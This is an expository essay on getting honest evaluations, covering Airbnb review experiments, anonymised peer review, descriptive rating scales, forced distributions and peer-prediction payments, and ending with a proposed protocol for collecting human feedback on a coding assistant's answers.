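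The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24% to 37%. The average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41 stars, and the share of five-star reviews fell from 63% to 58%. The reviews alone would suggest that the coupon had reached the less satisfied guests who usually don't leave a review.

But the ratings seem to have become a worse guide to the homes. When the first guest in the experiment gave a home five stars, the next reviewer's rating was about 0.02 stars lower if Airbnb had offered the first guest a coupon. Fradkin and Holtz advise caution about this comparison, because it covers only homes whose guests chose to leave a review. A comparison of all the homes is more reliable. In the year after their stay, later guests at the coupon homes spent an average of 0.08 fewer nights on Airbnb than later guests at the other homes, who averaged 5.59. This suggests that slightly more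 of the later guests at the coupon homes were disappointed, though they were no more likely to complain to Airbnb.

Ratings can become lower and less accurate at the same time. In an invented example, 100 guests leave reviews without a coupon. Of these, 63 give five stars, and 57 of those 63 had an excellent stay. A coupon then persuades another 50 guests to write reviews. Of these, 25 give five stars, but only 15 of them had an excellent stay. The other 10 wanted the coupon and didn't want to hurt the host. Across all 150 reviews, the share with five stars falls from 63% to 59%, and the share of five-star reviews from guests who had an excellent stay falls from 90% to 82%.

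We should therefore judge a way of asking by whether the evaluations agree more closely with an independent measure of quality. For a freelancer, this could be the experience of later clients, and for a computer program, a set of tests that the evaluators haven't seen. A simple measure of agreement is how often the evaluations put two things in the right order. Fradkin makes a similar argument in a blog post, also called *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, and suggests that review systems have improved so little partly because companies rarely wait long enough to measure such outcomes.

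An evaluator's confidential opinion is a good check on frankness, but it can't replace this test, because frank evaluators can still be wrong. The Dutch supervisors may have been frank when they wrongly marked down a resident's reasoning because the patient had come to harm.

### Changing the audience and the timing

Until July 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as it was submitted. A guest who reviewed first and criticised the host risked a bad review in return, and a host who reviewed first could praise the guest, hoping for praise in return. In *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) compared this system with one that hid both reviews until both people had submitted theirs or a deadline had passed.

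*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that when guests and hosts could not see each other's reviews before writing their own, guests were 12% more likely to write something negative and hosts 17% more likely. Guests' average rating fell by only 0.25%, roughly a hundredth of a star. Both sides also wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious about what the other had written, so some of the extra criticism may have come from people who would not otherwise have written a review.

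Guests also gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, apparently because they could no longer retaliate against a critical host. The change therefore removed some undeserved criticism as well as some undeserved praise. A researcher who counted only very low ratings would have concluded that guests had become less frank.

Hiding reviews for two weeks changed what people wrote, but Fradkin and colleagues found no evidence that it reduced adverse selection, the problem of poor hosts and guests staying on Airbnb because nobody can tell them from good ones. The design has few drawbacks apart from the delay before reviews appear, and it is probably worth adopting wherever two people review each other. But the tiny fall in ratings suggests that fear of a bad review was only a small part of why Airbnb ratings were so high. The delay also does nothing about sympathy, because the host still eventually reads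 the review.

Evaluators can also be hidden from one another. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested this at a 2022 conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, where reviewers discussed each paper on an online forum after writing their reviews. The researchers randomly divided the papers and reviewers into two groups and showed reviewers one another's names in only one of them. In both groups, the senior researchers running each discussion knew who the reviewers were, but the papers' authors did not.

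Some conference organisers had worried that anonymous reviewers would be ruder. The researchers had a language model score the politeness of 1,125 forum posts from 1 to 5. Posts averaged 3.73 when names were hidden and 3.71 when they were visible. The model scored the same post inconsistently, with a correlation of only 0.42 between two attempts, but the researchers averaged 60 attempts per post, which should have removed most of this noise.

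Anonymity may have affected whose opinion counted. For papers with both senior and junior reviewers, the researchers checked whose original score was closest to the final decision. A senior reviewer alone had the closest score for 50% of papers when names were visible and 40% when they were hidden. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and the researchers tested several other outcomes too, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive. It also doesn't show that anonymity led to better decisions, because senior reviewers may know more and the trial had no independent measure of the papers' quality.

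Junior reviewers didn't seem to need the protection of anonymity. They posted about as often whether or not they were anonymous, while senior reviewers posted more when anonymous. In a survey, reviewers who could see names felt slightly more comfortable expressing their opinions, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Better evidence supports keeping an evaluation from the person it is about. In the essay experiment by Benoît and colleagues, confidential comments matched the grades more closely than comments to the writer did. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* reports that on the freelance site oDesk, private feedback predicted a worker's future ratings better than public feedback did, even when those ratings were public. This is close to the test we want because the later ratings can come from different clients.

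When evaluations are confidential, the people evaluated can't learn from criticism they never see, or correct a false accusation. Confidentiality also works only if evaluators believe that their answers will stay private. Private scores on the freelance site began to rise as soon as the site announced that it would publish averages.

### Giving the points on the scale a meaning

On many sites, five stars now means that nothing went wrong. Clients don't feel dishonest giving five stars to ordinary work, because everyone else does the same. They should find it harder to describe that work as the best they have ever paid for.

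Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari tested this idea in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*. For 90 days in 2018, an online labour market added an optional private question to the form that clients fill in after a job. The site randomly assigned clients to different versions of the question. Each version had six possible answers, scored from 0 to 5 in the table.

| What the client rates | Answers | Average |
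|---|---|---|
| The freelancer overall | 0 to 5 | 4.59 |
| The freelancer overall | Terrible, Mediocre, Good, Great, Phenomenal, Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| The freelancer compared with others the client has hired | From "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
| The freelancer compared with the client's expectations | From "Much worse than I expected" to "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

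Clients chose the top answer 80.6% of the time on the numerical scale but at most 35.8% of the time on any of the descriptive scales. These scales also offered more positive answers than negative ones, so clients could distinguish good work from excellent work without saying anything unkind about the good work.

Garg and Johari checked whether the ratings were more informative, and not just lower, by looking at whom clients rehired. Clients who had called a freelancer the best they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as the average client to rehire that person during the test. Clients who had given a 5 on the numerical scale were 1.18 times as likely. Clients almost never rehired anyone they had rated below 5. The numerical ratings were therefore good for identifying unsatisfactory work, and the descriptions mainly helped to distinguish among satisfactory freelancers.

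Rehiring shows that the descriptions reflected the client's own opinion more closely. Garg and Johari also tested whether they reflected the freelancer's quality more closely, by comparing each rating with the average of at least three ratings the same freelancer had received from clients who saw other versions of the question. The scale that compared the freelancer with others separated good freelancers from mediocre ones better than the numerical scale did.

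This measure is fairly independent because different clients gave the ratings, but it may favour the descriptive scales. Most of the other versions were also descriptive, and two used the same wording as the comparison scale. If clients tend to read phrases like "well above average" the same way, descriptive ratings would agree partly for that reason and partly because of quality.

One version of the question told clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score. Their answers averaged 3.78, almost the same as the 3.76 from clients who saw the question without this reassurance. This is surprising, because clients on the site had raised their private scores when those scores began to have consequences. Clients may have assumed that the extra question was harmless, or may not have read the note. Some were clearly not reading carefully, because clients tended to choose whichever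 option came first when the site put the options in random order.

Descriptions don't remove inflation. On the comparison scale, more than 80% of freelancers were still rated "above average" or better. Companies would also have to translate the phrases into every language their customers use, and people in different countries may understand the same phrase differently. The test lasted 90 days, which is short compared with the nine years over which ratings on the freelance site rose.

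### Asking about actions and faults

Asking evaluators what they would do leaves less room for code words. "Would you hire this person again?" has a plain answer, while calling a freelancer "solid" lets the reader decide what that means. Employers on the freelance site were much more critical when asked privately whether they would rehire a worker than in their public scores.

That comparison changed both the audience and the question, so it doesn't show how much the wording helped. The answer can also depend on things other than quality. A couple may be delighted with their wedding photographer but have no plans to hire one again. Asking "Would you recommend this photographer to a friend who was getting married?" avoids that problem but brings back a little of the wish to be kind, because the couple gives up nothing by saying yes.

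Evaluators could also write about strengths, the most serious fault and the overall verdict in separate boxes. In a single box, a reviewer can surround a fatal objection with compliments or leave it out unnoticed. A separate box for the most serious fault makes the objection easy to find, and a reviewer who wants to omit it has to leave the box empty or write something false. The overall verdict shows how much the fault matters, which is often unclear from a long list of complaints.

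This argument is reasonable, but it needs to be tested by randomly assigning reviewers to forms with one box or several. A compulsory box for faults could lead reviewers to make trivial complaints about excellent work, which a reader or a reward model might then give too much weight. The form should therefore let reviewers say they found no serious fault.

### Comparisons and forced distributions

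As with appraisals, comparing two pieces of work cancels out any kindness the evaluator would have shown equally to both. It also avoids the problem that two evaluators may mean different things by a 7.

However, a ranking doesn't show how good the drafts are overall, since four terrible drafts and four brilliant ones both fill the same four places. One solution is to include the same reference draft in every set, so that readers can see how many drafts beat it. This also shows whether work is improving over the years, provided the evaluators' taste doesn't change. Comparisons also don't help when evaluators go easier on one draft than another, for example because its author seems nervous.

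A forced distribution goes further than a ranking by fixing how many people can get each grade. A company might require every manager to put a fifth of their team in the top grade. Ratings then can't inflate, because the share of top grades is the same every year. But the rule assumes that the true distribution never changes and is the same in every group.

This assumption is especially bad for small groups. Suppose that a fifth of all employees deserve the top grade and that they are scattered at random among teams of five. The chance that a team has exactly one of them is

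5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 41%

In the other 59% of teams, the rule forces the manager to give someone the wrong grade. A third of all teams have nobody who deserves the top grade, so an ordinary employee gets it. About a quarter have two or more who deserve it, and all but one of them miss out. On average, the number of top grades is wrong by 13 for every 100 employees. If the company applied the rule to groups of 100 instead, the figure would be about 3, because chance differences between teams mostly cancel out in a large group.

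The errors are worse when strong employees work together. Suppose the members of one team deserve 9, 9, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10, and the members of another deserve 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. If each manager must name a best and a worst member, the person who deserves a 7 gets the bottom grade and the person who deserves a 6 gets the top one, even if both managers follow the rule honestly.

Online customers often can't use a forced distribution. Someone who hires one freelancer a year, for example, has nobody to rank that freelancer against. Letting clients say that a freelancer is the best they have hired captures some of the same information, but they can say it whenever they think it is true, without a quota.

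### Paying for honest reports

Evaluators might be franker if they were paid more for honest reviews than for polite ones, but nobody can look up whether a paper is good. A simple solution is to pay two reviewers when they agree, but this can reward them for hiding criticism. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who privately thinks a paper is weak but expects the others to call nearly everything acceptable. That reviewer is more likely to be paid for writing "acceptable" too.

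As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20% of papers have a serious fault, and that a reviewer notices a fault in 60% of the faulty papers and wrongly sees one in 10% of the sound ones. If Ana notices a fault, there is a 60% chance that the paper really has one, but only a 40% chance that the next reviewer, Ben, will also notice one. If she is paid for agreeing with him, she is more likely to be paid if she doesn't report the fault.

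Peer prediction corrects this by paying for reports that help to predict other people's reports. Nolan Miller and colleagues proposed the original version in 2005. The organiser uses Ana's report to predict Ben's, then pays her according to how accurate the prediction turns out to be:

payment = constant + ln(probability given to Ben's actual report)

The organiser predicts a 40% chance that Ben will report a fault if Ana reports one, and a 15% chance if she reports none. The table shows Ana's average payment when the constant is £2 and Ben is honest.

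| What Ana noticed | She reports a fault | She reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | £1.33 | £1.14 |
| No fault | £1.43 | £1.58 |

Honesty pays better in both rows. Ana earns more by reporting the fault, even though Ben will probably disagree, because her report moves the organiser's prediction to the correct 40%.

The organiser needs to know all of these probabilities in advance, which is unrealistic for most evaluations. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for rankings and paying reviewers for each pair of papers they put in the same order. If reviewers independently get the order of two papers right 70% of the time, two honest reviewers will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A reviewer who reports the opposite of what they think has only a 42% chance of being paid if the other is honest.

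Under their assumptions, honesty gives a reviewer the highest average payment and also the best chance of reaching any given level of payment. This matters when the organiser pays a bonus only to people above some threshold, or when reviewers dislike risk. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) had observed in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that no existing method naturally gave this guarantee without strong assumptions.

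The ranking method makes the strong assumption that, before reading the papers, reviewers have no reason to expect one to do better than another. If everyone knows that reviewers favour famous authors, a reviewer who prefers an unknown author's paper will expect the others to disagree, and may earn more by ranking the famous author's paper first. The same could happen if everyone knows that people go easy on friendly answers from a chatbot. Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated rankings and data on people's sushi preferences, so they didn't measure whether it makes paid reviewers more honest.

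### Peer prediction for written comments

Language models make it possible to use peer prediction on text. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give one review to a language model and calculate how probable the model then considers another review of the same paper:

score = ln(probability of the other review, given this review and the paper's abstract)

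Including the abstract discourages reviewers from just repeating it. If the abstract says that the paper proposes a new algorithm, a review that says the same thing hardly changes the model's prediction of the other review. But suppose a reviewer writes that the second theorem is false, and this raises the model's probability that the other review will mention the error from 1% to 20%. The reviewer's score then goes up by ln(20), or 3.0, if the other review mentions the error, and goes down by only 0.2 if it doesn't.

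Lu and colleagues tried this on reviews from ICLR and the review site Yelp. Scores fell when they removed information from reviews. On the ICLR papers, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Including the abstract made the penalty for AI-generated reviews larger. Current models write better reviews, so the gap may have changed.

These results show that the scores can distinguish informative reviews from uninformative ones, but nobody in the study wrote a review to earn a high score. The theory also assumes that the model's probabilities are close to the real ones, which Lu and colleagues call a strong assumption. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, giving a model credit when its answer helps another model predict the answers of the rest.

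### What if everyone is polite in the same way?

Peer prediction works only if the other evaluators are honest. Suppose that every reviewer in the earlier example politely reports no fault, whatever they have noticed. Each of them then earns £1.84, because the organiser's prediction always gives that report an 85% probability. That is more than the £1.53 they would have averaged if they had all been honest. A reviewer who reports a fault when the others don't earns only £1.49.

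The damage politeness does to written comments depends on whether it removes the judgement or only puts it in code. If reviewers always write "promising" about bad papers and "excellent" about good ones, each review still helps to predict the next, so peer prediction rewards the code as much as it would plain speech. A reader who takes "promising" literally will still be misled. If other reviewers never mention errors in theorems, a reviewer who does loses 0.2 points every time and has no chance of gaining 3.0.

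People find these agreements in practice. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues told players a story about children who each secretly receive a sweet from the same house, then claim to have received one of two kinds. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds and could see what the others had claimed. Under one example set of payments, honest players would earn $0.91 a round on average, while players who all named the same sweet every time would earn $1.20 or $1.50.

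One experiment used a game about sweets to test peer prediction, which bases each person's pay on other people's answers. When agreeing on an answer paid better than honesty, most players did so, though they couldn't talk to one another. When the payments were changed to make this less profitable, players stopped agreeing on a single answer but still weren't honest. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth. The experiment shows that payments meant to encourage honesty can do the opposite, though reviewers may behave better, since a game about sweets gives people little reason to care whether their answers are true.

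There is also some evidence for such methods. The same paper describes a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a related method, the Bayesian truth serum, rewarded honest answers. That survey was anonymous and people answered it once, so they had less opportunity to learn what others were saying.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain why the problem is hard to remove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Students who grade one another's essays can see the length and the number of spelling mistakes at a glance. If they all grade by length, they will agree with one another without reading anything. The researchers prove that a system that only compares the students' grades, and doesn't know in advance how honest grades would vary, can't guarantee that careful grading earns the highest reward. Evaluators could presumably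 also reach agreement by following conventions of politeness.

They recommend checking a random sample of the grades against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. Students whose grades are close to the assistant's get a reward, and everyone whose grades aren't checked gets a fixed amount. A student then has a reason to read the essay carefully whenever

chance of a check × reward × improvement in the chance of matching > cost of the effort

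Suppose careful reading takes £2 worth of a student's time and raises their chance of matching the assistant's grade from 50% to 90%. With a reward of £20, the teacher has to check more than a quarter of the grades to make careful reading worthwhile. A student's reward doesn't depend on what other students do, so students can't gain by agreeing to be kind. The researchers found that this simple system needs fewer checks than systems that combine checking with peer prediction. They had used it for three years in a large class and report that it worked well.

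Checks require someone whose opinion we can trust. If the teaching assistant is also too kind, the students will learn to copy that kindness.

### A protocol for written feedback on AI answers

Suppose a company wants feedback on a coding assistant. It recruits 1,700 programmers and shows each one a programming question with two of the assistant's answers. One answer passes a full set of tests, and the other contains a serious bug that the company added deliberately. The company therefore knows which answer is better and can measure how often the feedback favors it.

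1. Collect the feedback on a separate page and tell the programmers, truthfully, that only an independent tester will read it. Benoît and colleagues tested confidential comments on essays written by people. For comments on AI systems, this step is only reasoned.

2. Ask which answer is better before asking for any comments, and show the two answers in random order. This is only reasoned. It should cancel out any general kindness towards the assistant, and it records a choice before the programmer starts looking for tactful words.

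3. Ask for a verdict on each answer, using descriptions instead of numbers. The options could be "useless", "needs major changes", "needs small changes", "ready to use", "better than most answers I get" and "the best answer I've had to a question like this". Garg and Johari tested scales of this kind on freelancers, but nobody has tested this wording.

4. Provide one box for the most serious fault and another for strengths. Let people say that they found no serious fault, and ask those who did find one how sure they are. The last question helps to separate polite hedges from honest doubt. This step is only reasoned.

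5. Invite users at random and pay them the same amount whatever they write. Airbnb's coupon shows that paying for reviews can get more of them without making them more accurate. Inviting people at random is only reasoned here, and the company should still record how many refuse, because the most dissatisfied users may be among them.

6. Pay a bonus to programmers who choose the correct answer in a random sample of the pairs. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's class tested a similar system for grading. For feedback on AI answers, it is only reasoned. The bonus should depend on the choice and not on how critical the comments are, or programmers will invent faults.

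7. Give half of the programmers the company's old form instead, chosen at random. Randomised comparisons of forms are well tested, including in the labour-market experiment. Someone who hasn't seen the answers should then read each programmer's comments and guess which answer was better. If the guesses are right 70% of the time with the old form and 76% with the new one, 850 programmers in each group would give the company about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company should keep the form whose comments lead to more correct guesses, even if those comments are kinder.

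8. Rewrite half of the faulty answers in a warm, apologetic tone without changing the code. This step is only reasoned, but it tests for the kind of politeness that does the most damage to a reward model. If programmers choose the correct answer as often as before but their comments stop mentioning the bug, they are softening their criticism of the friendly answers. If they start choosing the faulty answer, the friendly tone has affected their judgement, and a more private form will not fix that.
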